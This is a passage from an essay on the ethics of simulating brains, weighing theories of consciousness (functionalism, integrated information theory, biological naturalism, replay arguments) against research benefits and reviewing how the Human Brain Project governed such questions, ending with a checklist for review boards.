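In 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly and said it hoped to eventually simulate a human brain. Wright reports in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that Eon believes a perfect digital copy of someone's neuronal firing would have that person's memories and feelings. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that inferring experience from the simulation of a conscious system is "a category error". Wright also cites Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who has compared this inference to watching a simulated rainstorm and concluding that the computer is wet inside.

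Friston also doubts that a computer could ever fully simulate the human connectome, because people's synapses keep changing as they interact with the world. This is a weaker objection to a halt, because modellers can include changing synapses, though only crudely, and a simulation might not need to be complete to feel something.

The usual reply to the rainstorm analogy is that simulating some things does produce the real thing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. A good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious if consciousness is like arithmetic, but not if it is like rain. The analogy illustrates the view that consciousness is like rain, but gives no reason to believe it.

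Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, turn this reply into a test. They accept that an observer's description can't make a computer conscious. With enough ingenuity someone could describe almost any object as computing almost anything, so the states of the computation must be real differences in the machine, ones that change what it does when someone interferes with it. They write 𝔎 for the whole pattern of how a system's internal parts and outputs would respond to every relevant interference. If a conscious property Q depends only on that pattern, then

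if 𝔎(brain) ≅ 𝔎(machine), then Q(brain) = Q(machine)

where ≅ means that the two patterns have the same structure. A film of a brain fails the test, because poking one frame changes nothing in the next. A connectome sitting in a file fails too. So does a giant table listing the right output for every input, unless its insides also respond as a brain's would.

Kanai and Ma admit that the result follows almost immediately from their definitions, but it does establish that calling something a simulation can't settle whether it is conscious. Someone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to name what it lacks. The result doesn't show that consciousness depends on 𝔎, or that a conventional computer running a brain model has the right 𝔎, which Kanai and Ma leave open.

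No simulation will match a brain exactly, so they add a version for near misses. If small differences in structure can make only small differences in experience, then

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in structure

for some fixed number L. With L equal to 2, a structural difference of 0.1 would allow a difference in experience of at most 0.2. Nobody can yet measure either quantity, and L might be enormous. The inequality shows what modellers would have to find out before they could say that a model was too crude to matter.

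### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) specifies what a brain simulation would lack. Its supporters start from the effects a physical system can have on itself. They list the system's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them, then ask how much of that structure would be lost if the system were cut into parts. The amount lost however the system is cut is its integrated information, written Φ. On this theory, a system is conscious if it has more Φ than any system that overlaps it, however little it is doing.

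Suppose two switches copy each other's position at every tick, so that 01 becomes 10 and 10 becomes 01. Someone who knows both positions can predict the next state perfectly. If they replace the connections with random signals, they can't predict either switch's next position. The pair therefore does something that its parts don't do separately, so its Φ is above zero. If each switch copied its own position instead, cutting between them wouldn't make the next state any harder to predict, and Φ would be zero.

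A laptop could simulate the crossed switches with two bits of memory. But its processor fetches each bit, applies a rule and writes back the answer, so the physical causes run through its transistors in a pattern quite unlike that of the crossed pair. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch apply this to brains, comparing a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer. The computer would probably divide into many tiny systems with very little Φ each, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) makes the same point about the computer as a whole, whatever software it runs.

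IIT does not rule out artificial consciousness, though. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious as people are if its physical causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's. Koch (2018), in *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, likewise thinks that conventional computers would experience nothing but neuromorphic machines, whose circuits resemble neural tissue, might. A regulator who accepted IIT would ignore the mouse cortex simulation on the supercomputer Fugaku, however detailed it was, and inspect the wiring of brain-like chips instead. Under IIT, moving a model from a conventional computer to a neuromorphic one could make it conscious.

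Kanai and Ma agree with IIT that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself, but they question why its supporters treat a computer's hardware elements as the units. A combination of many hardware variables might better capture the machine's own organisation. They also question exclusion, IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. If exclusion is false, a simulated brain might have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons, whatever is true of its transistors. IIT's reassuring conclusion about supercomputers therefore depends partly on a postulate that other researchers dispute.

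### Biological views

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Much of his case is that brains don't separate into software and hardware. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it (or a simulated version of it) at an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes seem to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so a neuron's signalling is tied to its survival. Electrical fields and the exact timing of events may also matter.

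These details also affect Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. If no chip could do everything a neuron does, the patient's behaviour would change during the operation, and there would be less reason to think their experience stayed the same. Seth also cites Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. If consciousness does depend on the material a brain is made of, the patient's experience would change during the operation, and they might not notice.

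Another of Seth's arguments is about energy. A conventional computer can run the same program on different hardware only because it constantly corrects errors, which takes energy. Brains use very little energy, so any computation they perform may depend on their particular tissue and end when that tissue dies. Some researchers call this mortal computation. A digital computer might still imitate it, but Seth doubts that the imitation would be exact or count as the same computation.

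Seth says that these arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Brain simulation is an awkward case for this view because the model copies a brain's organisation but runs on an ordinary computer. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Seth holds that if computational functionalism is false, digital silicon machines very probably can't be conscious, whether or not consciousness requires life.

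On some biological views of consciousness, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack consciousness because it was made of the wrong material. In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) argue that no experiment could support this claim. If surgeons replaced a crucial part of a patient's brain with a chip that processed information in the same way, the patient would still insist that they were conscious and would perform identically in every test, so no result could reveal a loss of experience.

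On other biological views, living tissue processes information in ways that no machine can match. Researchers can test this, but they have to show both that the feature is unique to biology and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig find that recent proposals support one of these claims or the other, but not both. For instance, experiments link consciousness to how neurons combine signals along their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Klatzmann and Doerig also doubt that the brain's continuous, chaotic activity is an obstacle in itself. The weather is chaotic too, and digital forecasts soon drift away from the real weather, but computers can still reproduce how hurricanes form and what they look like.

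Two commentaries on Seth raise similar doubts. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further and says it is very unlikely that anyone can place convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of.

### The replay argument

Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum make a different argument against functionalism. They ask whether consciousness depends on what neurons do or on what they would have done in other circumstances.

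In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), Gidon, Aru and Larkum imagine a volunteer who sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Scientists record every spike in every neuron of her brain as she does so, then manipulate her brain in three steps.

1. They play each neuron's recording back into the same neuron with a voltage clamp, a device that holds a cell's voltage at whatever value the experimenter chooses. All her neurons fire exactly as before and she presses the button, but the neurons no longer cause one another to fire.
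2. They block every synapse with light while the playback continues. The neurons can't influence one another now, but they weren't doing so in step 1 either, and the firing is unchanged.
3. They cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive, and play the recording into both pieces. They could repeat this until her neurons lay scattered around the world, still firing on schedule.

Someone who thinks that firing causes consciousness seems forced to say that the scattered neurons see green. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say at which step the experience stopped, although the firing never changed. Gidon and colleagues work out where several theories would put it:

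| Theory | What consciousness depends on | Where the experience stops |
|---|---|---|
| Crick and Koch's early theory | Particular neurons firing | Nowhere |
| Recurrent processing | Feedback between cortical areas | Nowhere, if feedback matters only for the firing it causes |
| Global workspace; higher-order theories | Broadcasting information; monitoring one's own states | No clear reason to stop anywhere |
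| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electrical field, and so its shape | Probably step 3 |
| IIT | Neurons' power to affect one another | Step 1 |
| Searle's biological naturalism | The brain's biological causal powers | Unclear |

A functionalist can reply that the playback in the 2022 version destroys the brain's organisation at step 1, because the neurons stop responding to one another, so the experience may well stop there. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025) blocks this reply with a playback that leaves the neurons' interactions intact.

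They built a small simulation in which two input nodes feed a "visual cortex" of five neurons, labelled *a* to *e*. Green light turns on both inputs, and all five neurons fire. Red light makes only *b* fire, and blue light only *a*. The network is far too simple to be plausibly conscious, so it stands in for whatever computation the reader thinks is conscious. They recorded the neurons' voltages under green light, then played them back with a clamp. The clamp compares each neuron's voltage with the recording at every moment and injects current only when the two differ.

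When they showed the network red light during the green playback, the clamp supplied the input that *a* was missing, left *b* alone, and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, every neuron already matched the recording and the clamp injected nothing. Other cells made each neuron fire, just as they would have with the clamp switched off.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whether the subject sees green depends on which computation her brain performs.
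2. Which computation it performs depends on what it would do with every possible input, including inputs it never receives.
3. With the clamp on, the network produces the "green" activity for every input, so it no longer performs the original computation.
4. Under green light, however, the clamp does nothing, and every neuron behaves exactly as it would have anyway.

So switching on a device that does nothing could change or end the subject's experience. Gidon and colleagues call the device a counterfactual eraser because it removes only what would have happened under other conditions. They conclude that computation is a poor candidate for the basis of consciousness, and suggest that possibilities built into the brain's biology may matter instead.

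Functionalists can't easily give up the second premise. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that someone could match the changing positions of the atoms in a rock, step by step, to the states of any computation. Functionalists deny that this makes the rock a mind because it wouldn't have gone through the right states if its input had been different. If what would have happened doesn't count, they lose this reason for denying that the rock is a mind.

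They can accept the conclusion instead. The clamp is a powered machine attached to every neuron, and it has changed what the brain is able to do, just as packing a glass in foam makes it harder to break even if nobody ever drops it. Critics will answer that experience happens in the present, so it is strange for it to depend on a mechanism that never intervenes. That does seem strange, but supporters of IIT have to accept it too. Gidon and colleagues acknowledge that the clamp would sharply reduce Φ while leaving the brain's activity unchanged.

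Kanai and Ma suggest a third answer when they discuss an older puzzle by the philosopher Tim Maudlin about machinery that stands idle during a computation. They count something as part of the system only if it helps produce the system's present state. The idle clamp doesn't, since removing it would leave the activity unchanged, so perhaps it isn't part of the conscious system and the experience continues. But they also define the system's structure by how it responds to interference, and the attached clamp would immediately correct any interference with a neuron. To complete this promising answer, they would need to explain why the clamp counts as outside the system when it changes those responses.

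Even if the replay argument succeeds, it only weakens one reason for expecting simulated brains to be conscious. It doesn't show that they are unconscious, because clamping a living brain in the same way raises the same puzzle, and living brains are conscious.

Whether replayed brain activity is conscious matters for how laboratories store and repeat their simulations. Gidon and colleagues note that replaying agonising pain into an animal's whole brain would be cruel on some theories and equivalent to deep anaesthesia on others. Restarting a simulation from a saved state makes the computer redo the calculations, so a functionalist should treat the second run like the first. Displaying the stored voltages doesn't compute anything about the brain, and few theorists would worry about it.

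### How much doubt a limit needs

Together, these theories give real reason to doubt that a brain model on an ordinary computer could feel anything. But a precautionary limit would still be needed unless the theories made the chance of feeling low enough to ignore.

The calculation has two parts:

chance that a model is sentient = chance that ordinary computers can be sentient × chance that this model is, if they can

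Suppose a member of a review board thinks there is a 25% chance that ordinary computers can be sentient, and a 4% chance that a particular model is sentient if they can. Together these give a 1% chance that the model is sentient. The board in the earlier example needed that chance to be below one in 10,000. The table shows how sure its members would have to be that ordinary computers can't be sentient to meet that limit.

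| Chance that this model is sentient, if computers can be | Required confidence that they can't be |
|---|---|
| 4% | 99.75% |
| 0.4% | 97.5% |
| 0.05% | 80% |
| 0.01% | None |

These numbers are again illustrative, but they suggest that a board moderately sympathetic to Seth's view or IIT could let a project go ahead if it used a crude model. To approve a detailed simulation of a nearly complete brain, the board would have to be almost certain that computational functionalism is false.

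Such certainty is hard to justify now. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) concludes that theories on both sides are too speculative to support high confidence about whether AI systems can be conscious. Seth doesn't claim to have disproved functionalism, and IIT depends on disputed postulates. If Klatzmann and Doerig are right, no experiment could confirm that a machine lacks consciousness purely because of its material. The theoretical objection is therefore not enough to reject every limit, but it is a good argument against a low one and a reason for regulators to ask what kind of machine a simulation will run on.

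Gidon and colleagues think the greater danger is that people will credit machines with consciousness they don't have and then sacrifice human interests to the machines' supposed welfare. This is a serious objection to giving simulations rights, but a weaker one to pausing their construction, because laboratories that never create such a simulation won't have to choose between its interests and a person's. A pause would instead harm people by preventing useful research.

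### Treatments and displaced research

The most obvious loss from a halt would be in medical research. Wright, who is sceptical about mind-uploading, accepts that researchers might find faults in a brain and possible remedies much faster if they could recreate its mechanics and run them repeatedly. People with untreatable epilepsy or depression would suffer from a delay, and would have reason to resent suffering for the sake of a program that may feel nothing.

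Some researchers who grow neurons in dishes have already argued against precautionary limits on their work. Brett Kagan and his colleagues connected about a million rodent or human cortical cells to a version of the video game Pong, in a system they called DishBrain, and reported that the cells learned to play. According to *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023), Kagan's group argues that without evidence that the tissue is conscious, a ban could itself be unethical because of the benefits it would prevent. Milford and colleagues disagree. They doubt that DishBrain is conscious but think that later versions very possibly could be, and they draw on Metzinger's work on artificial suffering to recommend caution.

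The case also shows that halting only simulation could increase the chance of creating something that suffers. If a funder stopped paying for detailed models on computers, some laboratories would turn to living neurons, which both IIT and biological naturalism give more reason to worry about than simulations. Milford and colleagues base their own caution on a theory of consciousness built on Friston's work, though Friston considers it a category error to infer experience from a simulation.

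How much a limit would set back medicine depends heavily on which simulations it covers. Clinical researchers already use models of coupled brain regions to study epilepsy, and a limit on detailed whole-brain simulations would still allow these. The benefits of emulating a complete mouse or human brain are much more speculative. Twenty years of large simulation projects have produced useful tools and atlases, but no basis for estimating how many treatments would be lost.

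### Animal experiments

The argument from animal welfare is stronger, because few people doubt that mice can suffer. Suppose an experiment would hurt 100 mice, and researchers could learn the same thing from 100 runs of a simulated mouse. If the simulation has a 1% chance of being sentient and would suffer as much as a real mouse, the expected number of suffering subjects falls from 100 to 1. A halt would therefore increase expected suffering if it sent those researchers back to live mice.

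The advantage shrinks as the number of runs grows. At 10,000 runs, the simulation has the same expected number of suffering subjects as the 100 mice, and a laboratory might reach that total just by tuning the model. Building the model also requires killing some animals, and no existing simulated mouse could replace a real one in most experiments. For now, the argument supports allowing specific simulations that demonstrably replace animal experiments, with a cap on the number of runs, but not a general exemption for brain simulation.

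### Dudai and Evers's dilemma

Some of the most valuable simulations would be of mental illness, and these raise a problem that the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai and the philosopher Kathinka Evers pose about depression in *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* (2014). Depression is partly a matter of how life feels to the person who has it. A simulation without experiences may therefore leave out what researchers want to understand and tell them little. If the simulation does have experiences, researchers have created a depressed subject in order to study it, which may be wrong.

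Whether the dilemma holds depends on which theory of consciousness is true. If it does hold, it seems to help the case for a halt, since it implies that the useful simulations are the wrongful ones.

The dilemma is most serious if computational functionalism is true, because a model accurate enough to predict how a depressed brain responds to a new drug may then have to perform the computations that constitute feeling depressed.

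If integrated information theory (IIT) is true, the dilemma largely disappears, because a conventional computer could reproduce all the activity of a depressed brain, including its responses to drugs, without experiencing anything. Researchers could learn what they needed without harming anyone, and a halt would sacrifice valuable research without preventing any harm.

If consciousness depends on information processing that only living tissue can perform, the simulation would be harmless but might also be inaccurate. Dudai and Evers would then be right to worry that it would be uninformative, and researchers would lose little from a halt.

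Researchers may be able to avoid the problem by asking narrower questions. Studying how a drug alters the firing of one circuit doesn't require a model that feels hopeless, and scientists have learned about the chemistry of pain from tissue that presumably felt none. This approach doesn't work for questions about the feeling itself, such as why the same life seems worthless to someone one month and bearable the next. A funder could reasonably ask applicants which kind of question they want to answer.

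### Emulation and advanced AI

Some people interested in AI safety see a halt as a loss because a society unsure whether to trust its AI systems might use emulated people to check the systems' work or carry out safety research. An emulation of a trusted person would start with human motives, and its operators could copy it. A halt at the mouse stage would prevent human emulation, because no responsible team would attempt a human brain without first succeeding with smaller ones.

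Human emulations are unlikely to arrive in time to help with the transition to advanced AI. Max Schons, a lead author on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, has guessed that the first could arrive by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, if emulations of much smaller brains succeed first, and he allows for a further 20 to 50 years. If advanced AI arrives before then, human emulations will be too late. They might also be less trustworthy than they sound, because an emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change could drift away from the personality of the person scanned. And if emulated people would be trustworthy because they have human minds, that is also a reason to worry about copying them and putting them to work.

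The idea makes most sense if governments slow AI down for many years but leave emulation research free to continue. That is possible, but it is a narrow basis for rejecting a limit now, especially one that regulators could lift if circumstances changed.

### Too demanding or too weak

Blackshaw argues that the demands of Metzinger's proposed moratorium are impractical, while Ladak argues that they are insufficient. Both could be right. A worldwide ban lasting decades would require governments to police research into a property that nobody can measure. The ban could still miss a laboratory that created suffering by accident, and widening it to cover accidents would bring in many more projects and make it even harder to enforce.

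## Whether the philosophical questions should be settled first

The cases for and against a halt both depend on what consciousness is, which nobody has established, so anyone setting a limit has to decide whether to wait for an answer. Some people want philosophers to deliberate before researchers build advanced simulations. Others want both to happen at once, with philosophers working inside the simulation project. A third group wants to experiment first, because they think only better models will show what consciousness depends on.

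### Deliberating first

Rules are easiest to make before careers and companies depend on what they would restrict, but people who make rules early know very little about what they are regulating. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this as a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but can't yet see why they should. By the time the harm is plain, changing course is slow and expensive. Only a few groups now run brain-scale simulations and no large industry depends on them, so a limit would probably be less disruptive today than in twenty years.

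The McGill Daily adds a historical reason. Until the twentieth century, scientists routinely cut open live animals, believing either that animals felt no pain or that their pain didn't matter. The newspaper argues that simulated people present the first chance to secure a group's rights before anyone has oppressed it.

One objection to settling the philosophical questions first is that philosophers may never agree. Michele Farisco, a philosopher who worked in the Human Brain Project, writes on a research blog from Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics that scientists can now detect conscious activity in some patients but still have no theory of consciousness that they all accept. In *Can subjectivity be explained objectively?*, on the same blog, Pär Segerdahl suspects that the question is a trap. He compares people who try to explain subjective experience as one more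 objective phenomenon to cats chasing their own tails. If he is right, a rule that forbids simulation until philosophers have explained consciousness would forbid it permanently.

A deadline would help only if the rule also set a default in case the deadline passes without agreement. If the default is to forbid the work, opponents can win by continuing to disagree, and if the default is to allow it, supporters only have to wait. So it makes much more sense to demand a set of decisions that a committee could reach by voting than to demand a theory of consciousness first.

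### What needs an answer and what can stay open

Governments regulate experiments on mice without a theory of consciousness. They decide how much suffering to allow for what benefit, who issues the licences and when an experimenter has to stop. A limit on brain simulation needs similar decisions about how much risk to allow, who judges whether a project exceeds that level and when the work has to stop.

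People with different views of consciousness can often agree on whether to reject a particular model. The review board from the earlier examples rejects any model with at least a one in 10,000 (0.01%) chance of being sentient. Its three members disagree about whether ordinary computers can be sentient. A functionalist puts the chance at 60%, an undecided member at 25%, and a supporter of integrated information theory (IIT) at 5%. Each member multiplies their figure by the chance that the model under review is sentient, assuming computers can be.

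| Chance for this model, if computers can be sentient | Functionalist | Undecided member | IIT supporter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.4% | 1% | 0.2% | All reject it |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.025% | 0.005% | Two reject it, one accepts |
| 0.01% | 0.006% | 0.0025% | 0.0005% | All accept it |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the members' theories may change the verdict only in intermediate cases. A real board would disagree more often, because its members would also dispute the figures in the left-hand column. It would need a voting rule to settle disagreements, but it wouldn't need to find out who was right about consciousness.

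Some questions that sound purely philosophical still require a decision. Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Brain Project*, ask how complex a machine has to be before it is better to assume it has some moral status, and how much to assume. They don't answer, and perhaps nobody can with confidence. But a board that approves one model and rejects another has given a provisional answer, whether or not it meant to, and it should write that answer down so that others can challenge it.

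The board also has to say whether it wants to protect every conscious system or only sentient ones, because this affects what evidence it can use. Some researchers measure how complex a brain's activity is, meaning how far it is both unified and varied, and treat the result as a sign of consciousness. As Farisco points out, such a measure may show how conscious someone is, but it can't show whether the experience is pleasant or painful. A board that cared only about sentience would need other evidence.

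The board doesn't need to decide what consciousness is, or whether elementary particles have a trace of it. It also doesn't need to settle whether people should use the word "consciousness" for machines. Farisco doubts that they should. It can also leave open whether anyone can simulate a brain separately from its body, a question Dudai and Evers discuss, according to Technology Networks' *Brain simulation raises questions*.

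### Experimenting first

Henry Markram took the opposite approach in the early years of Blue Brain. He told Lehrer (2008, *Out of the Blue*) that his team had built a column of cortex and now just had to scale it up. "If we build this brain right, it will do everything," he said, and he confirmed that "everything" included self-consciousness. He also predicted that the computer would be talking within ten years. It still could not talk when Blue Brain ended sixteen years later, though the project had produced a detailed model of rat cortex.

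The reasoning behind this approach is better than the forecast. Theories of consciousness rely on observations of living brains, which nobody can take apart and put back together. With a good simulation, researchers could remove only one kind of connection, run the same trial again and see what changed. By doing this for many kinds of connection, they could learn which ones a brain needs to notice a faint light or report what it saw. Without such results, philosophers may be arguing about mechanisms that brains don't have.

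But these experiments can show only what a system does. If a simulated human brain said it was conscious, a functionalist would take this as strong evidence that it was. A supporter of IIT would have no reason to change their mind, because they would expect an unconscious computer running an accurate model to say the same thing. Better models could settle many disputes about mechanisms and still leave people divided over whether the models felt anything.

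Simulations teach researchers about brains only if someone compares them with real ones. *Brain in the Shell*, by Haueis and Slaby, describes the Human Brain Project's original plan to collect relatively little new laboratory data because it assumed that earlier research had already produced most of what it needed. Many neuroscientists thought most of the necessary data were missing. Haueis and Slaby also explain how the project could present the lack of comparison as an advantage, since researchers in a virtual laboratory can manipulate processes they can't reach in a real one. That may be useful for generating ideas, but a model that hasn't been checked against living brains can't show what consciousness depends on in them.

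Experimenting first is therefore reasonable for models so crude that both functionalists and supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) would approve them. Experimenting first with more lifelike models means taking the risk of creating a conscious mind before deciding whether that risk is acceptable.

### Philosophers inside the project

Putting philosophers inside the project is meant to avoid both problems. Stahl, Ogoh and Walter argue in *Rethinking ethics and compliance in interdisciplinary and big data-driven neuroscience projects* that ordinary research ethics works well when people already know what good conduct requires and a committee only has to check that researchers comply, but works badly for new questions. In their example, researchers long thought they could make a brain scan anonymous by removing the person's name and facial features. Later work showed that people could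 still be identified from these altered scans, so the scans legally counted as personal data.

Nobody could have settled that question by deliberating beforehand, because the answer depended on a discovery. The same will probably be true of some questions about simulated brains. Stahl and his co-authors therefore want philosophical inquiry to be part of the research, with training for scientists, credit for ethical work in promotion decisions, and boards that include patients and other outsiders.

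The danger is that a project will pay the philosophers who may need to stop it. The Human Brain Project is the best available test of this danger because it funded ethics work on an unusual scale.

### How the Human Brain Project did it

The project had an ethics and society programme from its start in 2013. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (Bitsch, 2023) collects retrospective essays by people who worked on it. One of them, Kathinka Evers, writes that the programme received about 5% of the budget and that a quarter of that share went to philosophy and neuroethics (the ethics of brain research). If the project cost around €600 million, philosophy and neuroethics received roughly €7.5 million.

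The programme's Foresight Lab, at King's College London, used interviews, workshops and short pieces of science fiction to study where the research might lead. Philosophers, mainly in Uppsala, analysed ideas such as simulation and consciousness. The Danish Board of Technology organised discussions with the public. Each scientific division had an ethics rapporteur, a researcher who passed on colleagues' concerns. In 2015 the project merged two committees into an independent Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the directors. Three of the board's early members recall that their mandate was unclear.

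None of these bodies seems to have had the job of deciding when a simulation should stop. Bernd Stahl, the HBP's ethics director, said in CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical direction of the HBP for the public interest* that "there is no final ethical arbiter" and that the programme encouraged open discussion to reach consensus. This is a sensible way to handle most disagreements, but a poor one in an emergency when one side wants to keep a simulation running and the other wants to pause it.

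Markram's reply to Albert Gjedde about turning off a conscious simulation shows the difficulty of settling the philosophical questions first. He called the simulation's rights "a topic in the ethics part" of the project. But the Foresight Lab's staff believed that scientists had to do the ethics themselves, with the lab's help, and repeatedly had to correct colleagues who thought the project had outsourced ethics to the lab. They would therefore have referred the question back to the scientists.

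He had some reason not to treat it as urgent. According to The McGill Daily, he told the same conference that simulations in the near future would be simpler than real brains "by a factor of billions", and that capturing all the biological detail might take 100 years. The Foresight Lab at first chose to study issues three to ten years ahead and set aside more speculative ones. This largely excluded conscious simulations.

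The programme's philosophers did discuss whether simulated minds could have experiences. Salles and colleagues suggest that researchers might find "islands of consciousness" in damaged brains. If such islands exist, a robot or program with only a partial or simplified model of a brain might also have some form of sentience. Other members considered more distant dangers. In *Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project*, Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues ask how a single research project should manage the existential risk that general AI might pose. But the programme's formal recommendations, which it called Opinions, were about data protection, military and other harmful uses of neuroscience, and trust in artificial intelligence. None appears to have been about the welfare of simulated brains.

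### Christen and colleagues on simulation-driven neuroscience

Some of the project's own advisers thought that its size and methods raised ethical problems of a different kind. In *Ethical Challenges of Simulation-Driven Big Neuroscience*, Christen, Biller-Andorno and colleagues (2016) identify two features of such projects. The first is that many researchers from different disciplines work with very varied data and answer to one large public funder. The second is that scientists use computers to carry out the research, and the needs of the simulation also guide their work. The paper examines what justifies research on this scale and how relying on computing changes the way scientists collaborate and produce knowledge.

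One author, Berit Bringedal, chaired the project's committee on ethical, legal and social issues from 2014 and then joined the Ethics Advisory Board. These roles gave her a close view of the project but also a stake in it. The journal printed seven responses. In one, David Trafimow asked how likely the impressive benefits were. A funder weighing those benefits against a risk of suffering would also need to know this.

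Swissinfo's opinion piece *The billions for the brain battle* gives concrete examples of this concern. When two experiments conflict, someone has to choose which result goes into the simulation. Someone also has to review the code, which ordinary peer review of scientific papers isn't designed for.

Reviewers need access to a brain simulation's code well before they need a theory of consciousness. A limit on simulation will refer to what a model contains, such as its cell types, its connections or its pain circuits. If only the team that wrote the code understands it, outsiders can't check whether the model stays within the limit.

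### What the ethics work changed

The clearest effect on the simulations was unintended. In 2015 the Foresight Lab brought the project's modellers together with rival groups that distrusted them. According to an essay in Bitsch, these meetings started a conversation with the makers of The Virtual Brain, the platform for coupled-region models, which later joined the project and became one of its main components. The Lab's former members call this unexpected result their main long-term impact on the project. They had wanted to improve collaboration, and nobody seems to have chosen coupled-region models because they were less likely to be conscious.

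The programme's work led the project to appoint a data protection officer, set rules for sharing data and form a working group on harmful uses. There is no sign that it led anyone to shrink, redesign or stop a simulation because the simulation might feel something.

The Human Brain Project's arrangement for working with ethicists may not have failed, since the project's models may never have come close to needing a limit. But it had weaknesses that would matter for a riskier project. The ethicists arrived late, because part of the simulation work came from Blue Brain and was already well under way. Many scientists saw their work as basic research and expected regulators or others to deal with any bad consequences. Former members of the project's Foresight Lab concluded that researchers like them need to be involved earlier and to have an accepted role with the bodies that govern a project.

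The largest change to the simulation programme came from scientific critics. According to Haueis and Slaby, more than 750 neuroscientists signed the 2014 open letter, which threatened a boycott. The following year, the board of directors took over the responsibilities of Markram and the two other executive directors. The project needed the critics' cooperation, and they were prepared to withhold it. An ethics board inside a project will need comparable power, such as control over the next stage's funding.

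### Whether solving consciousness would make things worse

The opposite worry, which has circulated among effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), is that scientists will succeed in explaining consciousness. They would probably need to know in detail how consciousness works to build a device that detects it, and engineers could use the same knowledge to create consciousness. Companies might want conscious products, which would be cheap to copy, and some of the copies might suffer. On this view, governments should treat research on the mechanisms of consciousness rather like research on dangerous viruses, and restrict what scientists can publish.

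The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who thinks he understands how to make an artificial consciousness, has proposed that whoever succeeds should switch the machine off, patent the method, assign the patent to a non-profit organisation and call a meeting of experts to decide whether to switch it on again. This is better than having no plan, but the experts would deliberate only after the machine had been conscious. A patent would also be a poor way to keep the method out of the wrong hands, because patented methods are published.

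The argument's first step is doubtful. Doctors can already find signs of consciousness in some unresponsive patients by measuring the complexity of their brain activity. Farisco's account, published by the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, explains why this measure is useful even though complexity may not explain consciousness. Doctors can calibrate it on people who are able to say whether they were awake. Nobody can calibrate a test for machines this way, so such a test may require more theory, though not necessarily complete instructions for building a mind.

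For brain simulation, a more serious problem with the argument is that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it. If functionalism is true, a team with a sufficiently accurate connectome and good enough neuron models could reproduce whatever makes a brain conscious without knowing what it was. Restricting research on consciousness wouldn't stop that team, and would make it less likely to notice that it had done so. It would also hold back research on which features a model could omit to be safe.

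The worry is more convincing when it is about people who want to design a conscious machine from scratch, because they need to know what to build. A narrow precaution would address much of it. Scientists could publish tests for consciousness and lists of features to avoid, but withhold a complete working design until an outside body had reviewed it. A general restriction on consciousness research would probably do more harm than good.

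### Questions to answer before the next stage

The Human Brain Project's ethicists considered listing the issues they expected and preparing a position on each, but they abandoned this "laundry list" because the possible issues seemed endless. Looking back after ten years, Stahl found that the issues had changed quite slowly, and he now argues more strongly for a list.

A project's board could answer the questions below each time the team wants to build a larger or more detailed model. Each answer is a decision, which the board can make without agreeing about consciousness. If any question goes unanswered, the project should stay at its present stage. The sample answers are for an invented laboratory that has modelled one piece of mouse cortex and wants to model a whole hemisphere.

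| Question | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| What will the new model contain that the present one doesn't? | Forty more regions of cortex and the connections between them, but no brainstem or body |
| What will it show that a smaller or cruder model can't? | How a seizure spreads from one region to another, neuron by neuron |
| Is the research about how a condition feels? If so, could a model without feelings answer it? | No, it is only about the spread of activity |
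| Does the limit protect all conscious systems or only sentient ones? | Only sentient ones |
| How likely does each board member think it is that the model is sentient, and why? | Estimates from 0.001% to 0.008%, each with written reasons |
| What chance is too high? | 0.01%, fixed before anyone saw the proposal |
| How many copies will run, and for how long? | At most 20 copies and 5,000 simulated hours, including failed versions and tuning runs |
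| Who decides, and what can they withhold? | Five people whom the funder appoints and the laboratory doesn't pay; four must agree before the funder releases any money |
| Which observations will stop the work, and who is watching for them? | A written list; the engineer on duty can pause every copy without asking permission |
| What happens to the copies after a stop? | The laboratory keeps the files and restarts nothing until the board has met |
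| Who outside the team can inspect the code and data? | Two reviewers from another university, who rerun part of the model themselves |
| When will the board look at these answers again? | After a year, or sooner if the laboratory changes the neuron model, adds a body or moves to brain-like chips |

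## Choosing the stage at which to stop

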